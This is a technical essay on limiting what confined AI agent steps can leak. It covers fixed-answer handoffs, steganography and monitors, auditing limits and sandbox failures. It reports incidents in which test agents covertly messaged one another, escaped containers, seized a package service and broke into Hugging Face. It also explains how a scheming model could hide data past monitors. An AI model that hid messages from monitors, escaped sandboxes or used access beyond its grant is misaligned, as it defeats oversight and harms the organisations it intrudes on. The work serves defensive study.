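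The US government's current catalogue of security controls doesn't set a universal threshold for covert channel capacity. Under its control on covert channels, quoted in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, an organisation looks for possible storage channels, timing channels or both, and estimates their maximum capacity. Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* lists optional additions, which include testing whether some of the channels are exploitable, reducing capacity to values the organisation chooses, and taking measurements in the system's real operating environment. Those measurements can show how a defence performs in practice, but not in the worst case.

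None of the catalogue's standard baselines, including the one for high-impact systems, contains SC-31. An August 2025 update left the baselines unchanged, according to *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*, a page from NIST, the US standards institute that publishes the catalogue. A company could therefore meet a standard baseline without looking for covert channels. Open Security Architecture describes the analysis as worthwhile for systems that hold export-controlled information and connect to outside networks. An agent workflow that reads confidential records and publishes on the web carries a similar risk.

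A company that chooses its own limit has to consider first how large its secrets are. If step B picks one of four answers every hour, it can leak at most 48 bits a day. The 1,000 complaint forms could contain up to 24 million bits if each fills a page, and leaking them all at this rate would take nearly 1,400 years, while leaking a 64-bit key would take 32 hours.

The company can keep keys out of step A's context, since A doesn't need them to read complaints. If some step must handle a key, a longer key that changes every day is much safer. If 48 bits leaked in a day, a 256-bit key would still have at least 208 unknown bits when it expired.

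If a complaint mentions a customer's illness, the company can't replace that secret the next morning. Even a slow channel will eventually leak it, so the company has to limit the total number of bits that leave over the life of the workflow. Whether a particular customer has complained is a single bit, so the first hourly message, which can carry two, could already reveal it.

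## Messages restricted to a fixed set of answers

A company can put the tightest limit on a handoff message by replacing free text with a fixed list of answers. If the company writes the list before step B sees any records, and B may only pick from it, the length of the list determines the most that B could leak. This limit holds regardless of the model's aims or its skill at hiding things.

### Why the number of options limits the leak

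Let S be the secret, R the reply, and k the number of options. Mutual information is the same whichever variable the calculation starts from, so

I(S;R) = H(R) − H(R|S) ≤ H(R) ≤ log₂ k

The first inequality holds because H(R|S), the uncertainty about the reply for someone who already knows the secret, can't be negative. The second holds because entropy is highest when all k options are equally likely. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) proves the same limit for computer programs in general, so one can bound a leak by counting a program's possible outputs.

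A series of n replies, each chosen from k options, has kⁿ possible sequences, so it can carry at most log₂ kⁿ = n·log₂ k bits. For example, two replies with three options each have nine possible sequences and can carry at most 3.17 bits.

Step C might choose each question after seeing B's last answer. Follow-up questions can make the answers more useful to C, but they don't raise the limit, because any rule for choosing questions allows at most kⁿ sequences of answers. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) proves a general version of this. For a deterministic system, the greatest leak is the logarithm of the largest number of outcomes an observer could see under any one strategy. Randomness in the system, such as a language model's, can't raise the leak above this limit.

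The actual leak can be far smaller than the capacity. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) describes a program that checks a 64-bit password and answers yes or no. Its capacity is 1 bit, but if the password is random, one guess reveals only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits, because the answer is almost certain to be no. In an example from *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016), ten combined channels leaked 0.1319 bits, while a bound based on capacity was 4.114 bits.

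In both examples, the analyst knows how the program behaves. The company doesn't know how a scheming model will behave, so it has to assume the model could use the full capacity to leak information.

### A budget for a 128-bit key

The average number of bits leaked can understate how serious a leak is. Mestel repeats Smith's example of a system that releases the whole secret one-eighth of the time. If the secret is a 128-bit key and the system otherwise reveals nothing, the average leak is about 16 bits, which sounds tolerable even though an attacker sometimes gets the entire key.

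Smith therefore proposed measuring how much the output improves an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. By this measure, the same system leaks about 125 bits. The number of options limits this kind of leak too, since a reply chosen from k options can multiply the average chance of a correct guess by at most k.

Suppose a confined step can read a random 128-bit key and sends replies chosen from three fixed answers. Each reply carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Eighty replies can carry at most 126.8 bits, which is less than the whole key, but 81 can carry up to 128.4 bits and so could leak all of it. At one reply an hour, 81 replies take less than three and a half days.

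As with the 64-bit session key, a limit just below the key's length gives little protection. After 80 replies, an attacker's chance of guessing the key could be as high as 3⁸⁰ / 2¹²⁸, or about 43%. After 40 replies, it is at most about 1 in 3 × 10¹⁹.

### Why later steps can't add to the leak

Step C may turn B's one-word answer into a long report, but the length of the report makes no difference to how much it can reveal about the records. This follows from the data-processing inequality. If a secret S affects an output E only through a message M, then

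I(S;E) ≤ I(S;M)

The proof splits the information that M and E together carry about S in two ways:

I(S;M) + I(S;E|M) = I(S;E) + I(S;M|E)

Once M is known, E adds nothing about S, so I(S;E|M) is zero. The last term can't be negative, so I(S;E) can't exceed I(S;M).

If B may answer only "falling", "steady", "rising" or "alarming", C's report can reveal at most 2 bits about the records, however long it is. The rest of the report can come from public background and what the model learned in training. This limit no longer holds if C can also read a log that A wrote, because the records would then also affect the report through the log.

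### L3M's three-word reader

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe an Amazon system for running agents, which includes a way to restrict replies to a fixed set of answers. They wrote L3M in Lean, a language in which programmers can also prove properties of their code. Each agent has a grant that lists what it may use, such as folders and network hosts. L3M turns the grant into tokens, and a tool can't act without the right one. Eisenach and colleagues treat the model as untrusted and assume that a planted instruction has already taken control of it. The model can then do anything the agent's grant allows, but nothing else.

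One example is an agent that sorts bug reports, which anyone can write. The agent calls a small program, which fetches a report and gives it to a fresh subagent with no network access and none of the project's files. The program asks the subagent one question, such as whether the report describes a regression in the parser, meaning that something in that part of the software has stopped working. It accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and converts any other reply, or a failure or timeout, to "unclear". The first agent receives only that word and doesn't read the report itself.

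The page can therefore pass at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, to the first agent in each call. This assumes the first agent learns nothing from how long the call took or whether it failed. Eisenach and colleagues state this as a limit on how far hostile text can steer an agent. The page can still cause a wrong answer, and the pattern is useless if the first agent also reads the page directly.

L3M's machine-checked theorems cover individual checks, but not the rule that limits a message to one of three words. One theorem shows that a new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's, and another that file tools can't name a path outside the agent's folders. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks together confine an agent, but they haven't proved this for the whole system, and they leave side channels out of scope. One word chosen from three can carry at most log₂ 3 bits, but whether anything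 else gets through depends on the rest of the system, including the operating system and the model provider's interface.

L3M's restrictions on tools made agents less successful. On 37 computer tasks, agents running Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 41.7% over three attempts when they had a command shell. The rate fell to 27.0% when they had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance. Eisenach and colleagues didn't measure how the three-word reader affected performance.

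### Using the same count for secrets

To protect a secret, the company would give the subagent the customer records instead of the bug report. The subagent would answer a question about the records, and each answer would again carry at most 1.58 bits. The limit now applies to information leaving a confined step.

Eisenach and colleagues make a similar argument for a private agent that can read a project's source code but has no network access. It sends questions to a research agent that can use the network but can't see the project. If everything the private agent sends fits in one message padded to a fixed width of k bytes, the data-processing inequality limits the total leak to 8k bits, however much the research agent sends out. Their sample question, "Find recent advances in adaptive gradient methods", is 49 characters long. Padded to 64 bytes, such a message could carry up to 512 bits,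 enough for four 128-bit keys.

This limit also depends on every message having the same length, because a varying length would carry information too. Mail must also be the only route between the agents, so the analysis must count or rule out the timing and number of messages, shared files, and anything else both agents can observe. The grants alone don't prove that no other route exists, and the current version of L3M doesn't enforce a limit in bits.

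Eisenach and colleagues have designed, but not built, an extension that would enforce a fixed set of answers. The private agent would send a short brief, and the public agent would do the research and return a menu of N options. The private agent's choice would carry at most log₂ N bits, or 8 bits for a menu of 256. The brief and anything in the options that derives from the secret also count towards the total.

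The extension would also track how many confidential bytes each agent reads and how many bytes it sends, since an agent can't leak more than the smaller of the two totals. For example, an agent that reads 64 confidential bytes and sends two 50-byte requests can leak at most 64 bytes, even though it sends 100.

In the complaints workflow, the company would have to write the questions and answers without using the records. The orchestrating program would check every reply, replace any that isn't on the list with a default answer, and release the reply on a schedule. Each run would also need a fixed number of replies, because stopping early would act as an extra answer. The company would have to count the replies across all runs for as long as the secret matters.

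A useful report could still fit within a small budget. It could answer ten questions with three possible answers each, such as whether delivery complaints rose, fell or stayed level. That allows 59,049 different reports, so each carries at most about 15.8 bits. The company could write a sentence for each answer in advance, so that no model needs to write the published text. This comes close to Lampson's masking, though B still picks the answers. The main drawback is that B can't report a problem nobody thought to list. B can also give false answers, and even one bit can do harm.

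### Numbers and lists

Many agents need richer replies than three words. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let a quarantined model return whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values, choices from a fixed list, and short lists of these, but no free text reaches the agent that acts. They reason that a number can't contain an instruction. Their design reduced the success rate of prompt injection to zero for a shopping agent, a calendar agent and a bug-fixing agent.

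These replies can stop an attacker's instructions and still carry a lot of information:

| Agent | Reply | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 6.9 bits per review |
| Calendar | Any selection from a week's 63 one-hour slots | 63 bits, if a program sorts the list and removes repeats |
| Bug fixing | A file number and two line numbers for each suspicious region | About 30 bits per region, with 1,000 files of 1,000 lines |

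A whole number with no upper limit can carry an unlimited amount of information. Jacob and colleagues limited the length of lists to stop an attacker from smuggling in text through a long list. A company worried about leaks would also have to set a range for every number.

Ordinary code can reduce these totals before the reply goes any further. The shopping agent combines the reviews' scores into two medians. If a program did this and passed on only the medians, each would have 21 possible values, because a median can fall halfway between two scores. By the data-processing inequality, the two medians together could carry at most 8.8 bits about the reviews, however many there were. Passing on the number of reviews as well, as the shopping agent does, would add to the total.

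### Requests limited to declared capabilities

In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) applies the count to a model's requests for tools. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent can load for a particular job. Its manifest declares a set of capabilities, D, such as reading files or using the network. Metere treats the model as an adversary that may request anything.

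A checker stands between the model and the computer. If a request's capability is in D, the checker returns the name of that capability, and otherwise it returns a denial. With |D| declared capabilities, there are |D| + 1 possible results, so each result carries at most

log₂(|D| + 1) bits

The checker's only input is the request, so by the data-processing inequality its result also cannot reveal more than the request did. Metere's worked example is a skill that summarises web pages. The skill declares two capabilities, which gives a limit of log₂ 3 bits, the same as for L3M's three-word reply. An analysis of its script then shows that the skill also writes to a cache. Once the operator declares this third capability, the limit rises to 2 bits.

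Metere presents the formula as a limit on what a model can leak with each request, but the formula counts only the names of capabilities. A request also passes arguments to the tool, such as a web address or a file path. If a skill may contact any address within a domain, the choice of address can carry far more than 2 bits. Metere suggests summarising or redacting arguments to tighten the limit, but the limit doesn't hold for the whole request unless the arguments are fixed or their possible values are counted too.

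Metere gives proof sketches for the paper's four theorems, which concern permissions and the record of actions. Under one theorem, no request for an undeclared capability can reach the computer's tools, whatever the model does, provided that every request passes through the checker. The overall argument also depends on the surrounding software being correct. The theorem about scripts requires an analysis that never misses an effect, but the default implementation searches the code for known patterns. The guarantee does not cover side channels or messages to the user. In the complaints workflow, step B's text would count as a plain message, so the theorems would not cover what it leaks.

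### Limiting the length of a hint

Software debugging is hard to limit to a fixed set of answers, because nobody can list in advance everything a bug report might need to convey. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) instead allows short free-text messages. Its Explore Agent reads untrusted material but can't take privileged actions, while its Safe Agent can take those actions but never sees the material. At each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint about what to do next. It can see the Safe Agent's work so far, so it needs to supply only what is missing. The system truncates or blocks hints that are too long, and a separate model blocks those that look like prompt injection.

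The tests of Twin Agent covered 232 debugging tasks from SWE-bench Lite, the AgentDojo benchmark, and 60 customer-management and finance tasks from DecodingTrust-Agent. The debugging attacks tried to make the agent delete a file or write a code into one. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for an undefended agent and the second is for Twin Agent.

| Tasks and model | Hint limit | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
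|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging, GPT-5.2 | 100 characters | 61.2% → 62.5% | 97.0% → 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 characters | 61.9% → 62.9% | 41.5% → 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 100 characters | 95.0% → 95.0% | 10.0% → 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 characters | 96.7% → 93.3% | 26.7% → 3.3% |

Twin Agent was nearly as useful overall as the undefended agents, though completion of AgentDojo's Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%. A version that allowed no communication between the two agents completed none of the debugging tasks, so even a short hint helped a great deal.

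The table can't show the effect of hint length, because the 200-character test also used different tasks and a different model. Hu and colleagues separately varied the limit from 50 to 200 characters on the debugging agent. Longer hints improved task completion but also made attacks more likely to succeed. They measured completion on only 20 tasks, so the shape of the trade-off is uncertain.

Hu and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for Twin Agent. With a 100-character limit, it succeeded on 11 of the 232 debugging tasks, or 4.7%. The Explore Agent passed on the attacker's text in every test of that stage, so the protection came from the detector and the Safe Agent's resistance. When they repeated the 11 successful cases five times each, none of the 55 runs succeeded, which suggests that success depended partly on chance.

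Their security argument is that it's hard to find a short text that both gets past the detector and persuades a current model to do something harmful. They offer no formal guarantee and acknowledge that stronger attacks might work. The argument depends on a length threshold below which a message can't take control of the Safe Agent and so does little damage.

A leak has no such threshold, because even the first few bits can reveal something. Suppose the Explore Agent read the customer records and the Safe Agent had network access. At eight bits per character, a single 100-character hint could carry up to 800 bits, as much as about 505 three-way replies, and the Explore Agent may send a hint at every step. A scheming model wouldn't need to persuade its twin, the Safe Agent. The detector could also miss the leak, because it searches for suspicious instructions and a leaked record need not contain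 any.

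## Free-text messages and what monitors can bound

A sender can leak information through prose just by choosing between words, and ordinary prose offers many such choices. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) describes a censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" Both versions give the same news, so the reply suggested that the choice of word meant something to the recipient.

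Suppose step B finds that complaints are rising, and 1,000 different paragraphs would report this equally well. The finding, one of four, carries at most 2 bits, and the choice of paragraph has room for almost 10 more. When the wording W determines the finding F, the entropy splits into two parts:

H(W) = H(F) + H(W|F)

The company wants only the first part. A fixed list of answers reduces the second part to zero, but free text leaves it large even when the sender is honest, because a language model can word the same finding in many ways. Checking that the finding is correct gives the company no information about the second part.

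### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories described the standard version of this problem in a 1984 paper. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only through a warden, who reads every message and passes on only those that look innocent. Hiding a message's existence in this way is called steganography. Encryption hides only the content, so an encrypted note would make the warden suspicious.

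According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons used the prison story to get academics interested in a problem from nuclear arms control that was still classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. A sensor might be allowed to report the number of missiles but not their location, so each side had to consider whether the other's sensors could smuggle out forbidden data with the permitted data. The company has much the same problem with step B, which must report something to be useful.

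A passive warden only reads the messages, while an active one also changes them, as the censor did. In the complaints workflow, steps B and C are the prisoners and the orchestrating program is the warden. The program can be passive or active, and the choice matters because reading alone has firm limits on what it can reveal.

### When hidden content is undetectable

*Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions (2024)* restates a definition that Christian Cachin proposed in 1998. Let C(x) be the probability of message x in ordinary traffic, and S(x) its probability when the sender is hiding something. The divergence between them is

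D = Σ C(x) log₂ (C(x) / S(x))

The hiding is perfectly secure if D is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are identical. No test of the messages can then do better than guessing, however much computing power the warden has. If D is small but positive, each message provides a little evidence. Over n independent messages the divergence grows to nD, so a warden who sees enough messages may detect the hiding.

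Cryptographers have also studied a weaker standard, under which the distributions may differ but no feasible computation can tell them apart. They proved that this kind of hiding is possible if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Most modern cryptography relies on that assumption.

Both standards compare a message with ordinary traffic, but a company that distrusts its model may not know what ordinary traffic looks like. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that collecting innocent examples of a model's reasoning requires already knowing which examples are innocent. Looking for strange text doesn't solve this, because hidden content can look normal and strange text can be a harmless by-product of training. *Despite Instructions* (2026) reports that some frontier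 agents formed covert signals without being taught them, even though a monitor inspected every message.

### What a clean result means

If the company's monitor finds nothing in a year of handoff messages, either nothing leaked or the monitor couldn't recognise the leak. Beyond some point, improving the detector won't show which is true, because no detector can find perfectly hidden content.

The company could instead hire testers to hide secrets in messages using known methods and see whether its defences destroy them. If they destroy every secret, the company has good evidence that its defences work against those methods, but no evidence about methods the testers didn't know, which a scheming model might use.

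A limit that covers every possible method can come from counting the messages that could get through, as with the 24,000 bits for a page of 3,000 characters. If the orchestrating program accepts only lower-case letters and spaces, there are 27 symbols, and the limit falls to

3,000 × log₂ 27 ≈ 14,265 bits

That is still enough for 111 encryption keys of 128 bits each. With free text, the company can have either a limit that covers every possible leak but is too high to protect a short secret, or encouraging test results that cover much less.

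### An outgoing monitor with a capacity budget

An active warden can try to leave no room for hidden content without first detecting any. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that processes everything an agent sends out. The paper assumes that the agent is already trying to leak data, but that the monitor and the computer running it can be trusted.

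Each free-text message passes through a fixed sequence of stages, each of which can approve, rewrite, delay or cancel it. The monitor first normalises the text, converting variants that look the same to a reader into one standard form. Later stages search for credentials, estimate how much hidden data the message might hold, and further restrict how the sender can express it. The last stages control when and how often messages leave. If an enforcing stage crashes, the monitor cancels the message.

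The monitor also keeps a budget of bits for each destination, which refills at a set rate. It deducts an estimate of the hidden data each message might hold, and when the budget runs out, it delays or cancels further suspicious messages. Metere describes these estimates as deliberate overestimates. That makes sense for text that looks random, but text with the same distribution as ordinary prose has nothing unusual for the estimator to count. To guarantee a limit, the monitor would have to deduct every message's full capacity, and a single page could use up a budget of thousands of bits.

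To measure what remains, Metere built 15 working test methods for text, images and audio, each with a matching receiver. The tests plant random bits X, run the message through the monitor, and record the bits Y that the receiver recovers. They then estimate the mutual information I(X;Y), with a correction for small samples. This works better than converting the receiver's accuracy into a capacity, because a receiver that only guesses might get 48% of the bits right, and the usual formula would then give a capacity of about 0.001 bits for a channel that carries nothing.

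With every defence switched on, 14 of the 15 methods recovered nothing. The exception was a method for images. The monitor limits it to 3 bits per image by default, because blocking it completely would ruin the pictures. A tester who needed only one bit per image could still get that bit through.

The default settings are much weaker. They block credentials and make changes that a reader wouldn't notice, but only log what the more intrusive stages would have done. At these settings, the monitor reduced the measured capacity of the text methods by 60.2% on average, compared with 100% under full enforcement. Four of the text methods kept all their capacity, because the monitor flagged every attempt to use them but didn't stop the leaks.

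The quantity Metere calls residual capacity is only the information that one particular receiver recovered. By the data-processing inequality, a receiver can't recover more information than the delivered message contains, though it may recover much less. The tests therefore give a minimum for the information that remains, and a score of zero means only that the tested method failed. The text benchmark used only 20 trials for each method and setting. Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the monitor.

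Metere acknowledges that some leakage will always remain, because the agent can convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message. The agent can also leak information through the timing of its messages. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the tested timing channel open, while releasing messages at a constant rate closed it.

In one optional stage, a language model rephrases the whole message, which discards the sender's phrasing and anything hidden in it. Metere considers this the strongest text defence but left it out of the benchmark because its output varies from run to run. If the rephrasing model is unavailable, the original text passes through that stage unchanged. A company worried about scheming would also need a rephraser it trusts more than step B. Because rephrasing is meant to preserve meaning, it doesn't prevent leaks through the meaning itself, such as which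 finding step B decides to report.

### Measuring hidden content by its usefulness

Anwar and colleagues look at what a message allows its recipient to do. They compare a receiver, who may know how to read the hidden content, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. An auditor gives both the same task, with and without the message, and scores their answers.

Let U be the best average score on the task. The message's usefulness to the receiver is the improvement it brings:

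I_rec = U_rec(with message) − U_rec(without message)

The sentinel's improvement, I_sen, has the same form. The steganographic gap is the difference between them:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Dividing Δ by I_rec gives the share of the message's usefulness that only the receiver can access. In one test, the message raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points and a partly informed sentinel's by 37, so the share was about 0.29. With a sentinel that knew nothing of the receiver's private vocabulary, the share rose to 0.92. Measuring the gap doesn't require a reference collection of innocent text, and in principle it can expose a hidden message even when the text is statistically indistinguishable from innocent text.

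The measure depends heavily on the task the auditor picks. Anwar and colleagues disguised part of a set of reasoning texts and gave the models two tasks. The gap stayed near zero when the models had to answer the original problem, because the useful numbers were still readable, but it was large when they had to detect whether the text mentioned being under evaluation. An auditor who tests whether step B's analysis helps a reader guess customers' names could similarly miss a leak about their illnesses. Anwar and colleagues suggest using a set of tasks based on specific threats, which reduces the problem but leaves out threats nobody has thought of.

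A weak sentinel can also produce a gap simply because it understands less, so the result is more convincing if the gap persists with several capable sentinels. A scheming receiver might do badly on purpose to make the gap disappear. Anwar and colleagues reply that it would have to match the sentinel's score, which is hard if it doesn't know the sentinel's identity. They acknowledge that the test misses content the receiver acts on only after the audit has ended.

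Confinement also has to stop leaks that aren't hidden from the sentinel, and the gap doesn't detect these. In another experiment, a model learned to write summaries of loan applications in a tone that revealed the decision it would make. The sentinel read the tone at least as well as the receiver, so there was no positive gap, which is the right result for a measure of steganography. But the gap would also be zero if the company published a report that any attentive reader could use to identify a customer, and the leak would be no less harmful to the customer. To find open leaks, the company would have to look at the sentinel's own improvement as well as the gap.

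### Audits that see only the messages

In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) ask what an auditor could certify by watching messages if it knew exactly what ordinary traffic looks like. Their auditor knows how private records are distributed, how an honest sender would behave, and the exact distribution of the messages sent, but not which private record is behind each message.

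That gap in its knowledge is enough to defeat the audit. Suppose half of all records contain some private fact, and the messages come in two ordinary kinds, equally common. These totals don't show whether the kind of message has anything to do with the fact, so the leak could be anything from nothing to a full bit. In general, if S is the secret and M the message, the totals allow any leak from zero up to

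G = H(S) + H(M) − min H(S,M)

The minimum is taken over every way of pairing secrets with messages that fits the totals. In the example, G is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

Auditing each message separately can make the problem worse. If one kind of message is twice as common as the other, G is 0.459 bits for one round. If the sender also knows both secrets before writing the first message, G is 1.394 bits for two independent rounds, about three times as much.

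Checking that the work is done correctly doesn't help much either. Pandey and colleagues construct two senders that read an incident report and tell a receiver which of 16 routes to take. Both always choose the right route, and both produce the same distribution of routes, messages and receiver actions. But one reveals only the 4 bits needed to specify the route, while the other also reveals one bit about a private field.

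They also tested leaking senders built on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. One slightly altered the distribution of messages and conveyed a private yes-or-no fact in all 8,192 test rounds. It routed 98.60% of incidents correctly, compared with 98.90% for the honest sender. Another preserved the distribution and still conveyed the fact in 97.7% of rounds. The table gives the chance that each monitor would rate a leaking sender's output as more suspicious than an honest sender's, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

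| Monitor | Sender that altered the distribution | Sender that preserved it |
|---|---|---|
| Checks message structure | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Checks characters in the text | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Knows how the altering sender works, one message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Same monitor, 16 messages | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| Knows the code and the private fact, 16 messages | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The monitors that looked for generally suspicious text were useless against both senders. Monitoring with knowledge of the method helped a lot, but only against the sender that altered the distribution and only over many messages.

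The honest sender's instructions prohibited disclosing the administrative fields, but 18.8% of its messages stated at least one of their values. Traffic that matches an honest model's can therefore still leak private information.

The company has an advantage over this auditor because its orchestrating program can record which complaint forms led to which handoff message. But each combination of a thousand forms would occur only once or twice, which is far too few times to learn how the messages depend on the forms. Pandey and colleagues also prove that even an audit with a complete record of which forms led to which message can fail if the sender and receiver share a fresh secret key for each message.

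Their remedy is to let less through. Software reads the route from each message and replaces the message with one standard text for that route, or with a rejection. The receiver makes the same decisions as before. Whenever the route is correct, the text depends only on the task, so private information can get through only when the sender chooses a wrong one. For a private fact that is equally likely to be true or false on every route, the remaining leak is at most

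2ε bits

where ε is the share of messages with the wrong route. The leaking sender made 115 errors in 8,192 rounds, so the limit was about 0.028 bits per message. It covers every sender with that error rate, including one that shares a key with the receiver.

Counting the 17 possible texts would have given a limit of 4.09 bits. The much lower figure depends on knowing the right route for each incident, and the company has no list of right answers for step B's analysis. It could have people check a sample, but only if the question has an answer they can agree on. Pandey and colleagues state that their result does not cover receivers that need free text.

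### Leakage over successive agents

In many workflows, several steps read confidential material of their own. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, study a chain of N agents in which agent i reads a secret Sᵢ and passes an output Oᵢ to the next. They assume that the secrets are independent, that each agent's output reveals at most εᵢ about its own secret, and that earlier secrets reach later agents only through the outputs. They prove that the final output satisfies

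I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σ 2^(N−i) εᵢ

If every agent has the same limit ε, the total is at most (2^N − 1)ε, which is 31ε for five agents. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri conclude that leakage by early agents grows exponentially as it moves down the chain.

An upper limit doesn't show that the leakage really grows like that, and their own assumptions lead to a much lower one. What an output reveals about all the secrets so far splits into what it reveals about the newest secret and what it reveals about the earlier ones, given the newest. The newest secret is independent of the earlier ones, which reach this agent only through the previous output. So, by the data-processing inequality,

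I(Oᵢ; S₁, …, Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ + I(Oᵢ₋₁; S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁)

Applying this to each agent gives a total leak of at most Σ εᵢ, or 5ε for five agents that each have a bound of ε. The published proof gives 31ε because it counts earlier leaks again at every later step. Under these assumptions, leaks from separate secrets can add up but can't double at each handoff.

In the complaints workflow, suppose step A's message can carry at most 16 bits about the records, and step B also reads an unrelated confidential file. If B's message reveals at most 8 bits about that file, it can reveal at most 24 bits about the records and the file together. The doubling formula would give a limit of 40 bits.

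The experiments don't show doubling either. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained chains of small Qwen and LLaMA models on medical and financial questions. With the largest model on the medical questions, estimated leakage rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. These figures are averages of what each agent revealed about its own secret, not totals for the final output. The theorem holds each agent's limit fixed, so a rise in the average can't confirm it. The rise does suggest that agents in longer chains revealed more about their own secrets, which is a reason to measure a chain as a whole.

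Training the agents to reveal less reduced the average leakage estimate to 0.06 with two agents and 0.14 with five. The share of harmless questions they answered correctly fell from 95% to 89% with two agents and from 87% to 81% with five. The estimates come from a small neural network that measures the statistical connection between each output and its secret. Apart from sampling error, the network can only underestimate this connection, because it may miss a pattern that another reader could use. A low estimate therefore doesn't put an upper limit on what a scheming model could send.

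## Sandboxes, shared machines and failures of containment

Limiting step B's handoff message does little to stop leaks if B can also write to a folder that step C reads. Whether B can do that depends on the software and hardware the workflow runs on, most of which the company didn't build.

### What a partition rests on

When the orchestrating program approves step A's request for a customer record, a tool server (a program that does one kind of job for the agents) fetches the record. If A writes code to process the record, the code runs in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with little access to anything outside it. Most sandboxes are containers or virtual machines. Containers share the kernel of the machine they run on, while each virtual machine has its own kernel. Both run on top of the machine's operating system and processor.

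Suppose the company's policy correctly keeps step A off the network and step C away from the records. One fault in any layer can still defeat it:

| Layer | Example of a fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrating program | It starts step A with step C's credentials | A can both read the records and publish |
| Tool server | A server that A may use has its own internet connection | A may reach the internet indirectly |
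| Container or virtual machine | Two sandboxes share a writable folder | C can receive more than the handoff message |
| Operating system | A flaw in the kernel gives A's code control of the machine | The machine no longer enforces A's restrictions |
| Processor | A and C share a cache | A's work affects how fast C's code runs |

A review of the policy would find nothing wrong in any of these cases.

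*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, sets out what belongs in an agent's trusted computing base. The base includes the host operating system, the sandboxing, the policy, and the reference monitor, which is the code that permits or refuses each action. If the system uses information labels, the base also includes the code that attaches and tracks them. Tools generally stay outside, except for any parts that enforcement depends on. A server that supplies software packages is one such exception if it is the only barrier between step A and the internet, and the company then has to trust it as much as the kernel.

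The position paper also assumes that the model may attack the trusted computing base. Every interface the model can reach must therefore withstand hostile use, just as a kernel must handle any request from a hostile program. Ordinary software would struggle to meet this standard. The company can read a few thousand lines of orchestrating code, but the Linux kernel has more than 30 million, although any one machine runs only a fraction of them.

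### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. In six runs, a model had done so and then gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the access.

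The tests took place in an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected, so the models could get online without breaking through any barrier. Neither company knew about the connection.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate doesn't show how dangerous an open connection is, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of the runs had one. In the complaints workflow, step A's machine could be online even if the policy gives A no network access, so the company should test the connection from inside A's sandbox before every run.

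### A shared service in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI ran its tests in separate containers without direct internet access, but this barrier had a gap. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service that could fetch packages from public registries. In its first disclosure, in July, OpenAI (2026) called this setup "a highly isolated environment".

But many of these supposedly separate runs could both write to the package service and read from it. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents in training runs began leaving one another messages there in May. They didn't need a software flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials. Kemmerer's shared resource matrix could have exposed this channel, since the row for the service's stored files would have contained both an R and an M. The matrix would not have predicted the later events,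 which depended on flaws in the service itself.

By May 26 agents had reached the internet through the service, and in late June they gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline on July 5, withdrew the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the vulnerable routes it knew about, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

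They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of its production workers, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

Other layers failed in the same month. On July 9 two agents gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. Separate network controls kept one of them off the internet until it got around the controls through the package service. On July 19 agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get out of a container and onto the machine beneath it. That day, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access. Resetting the agents' contexts had not prevented this, because the material was in storage that both groups could reach.

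OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised there was no need to stop it.

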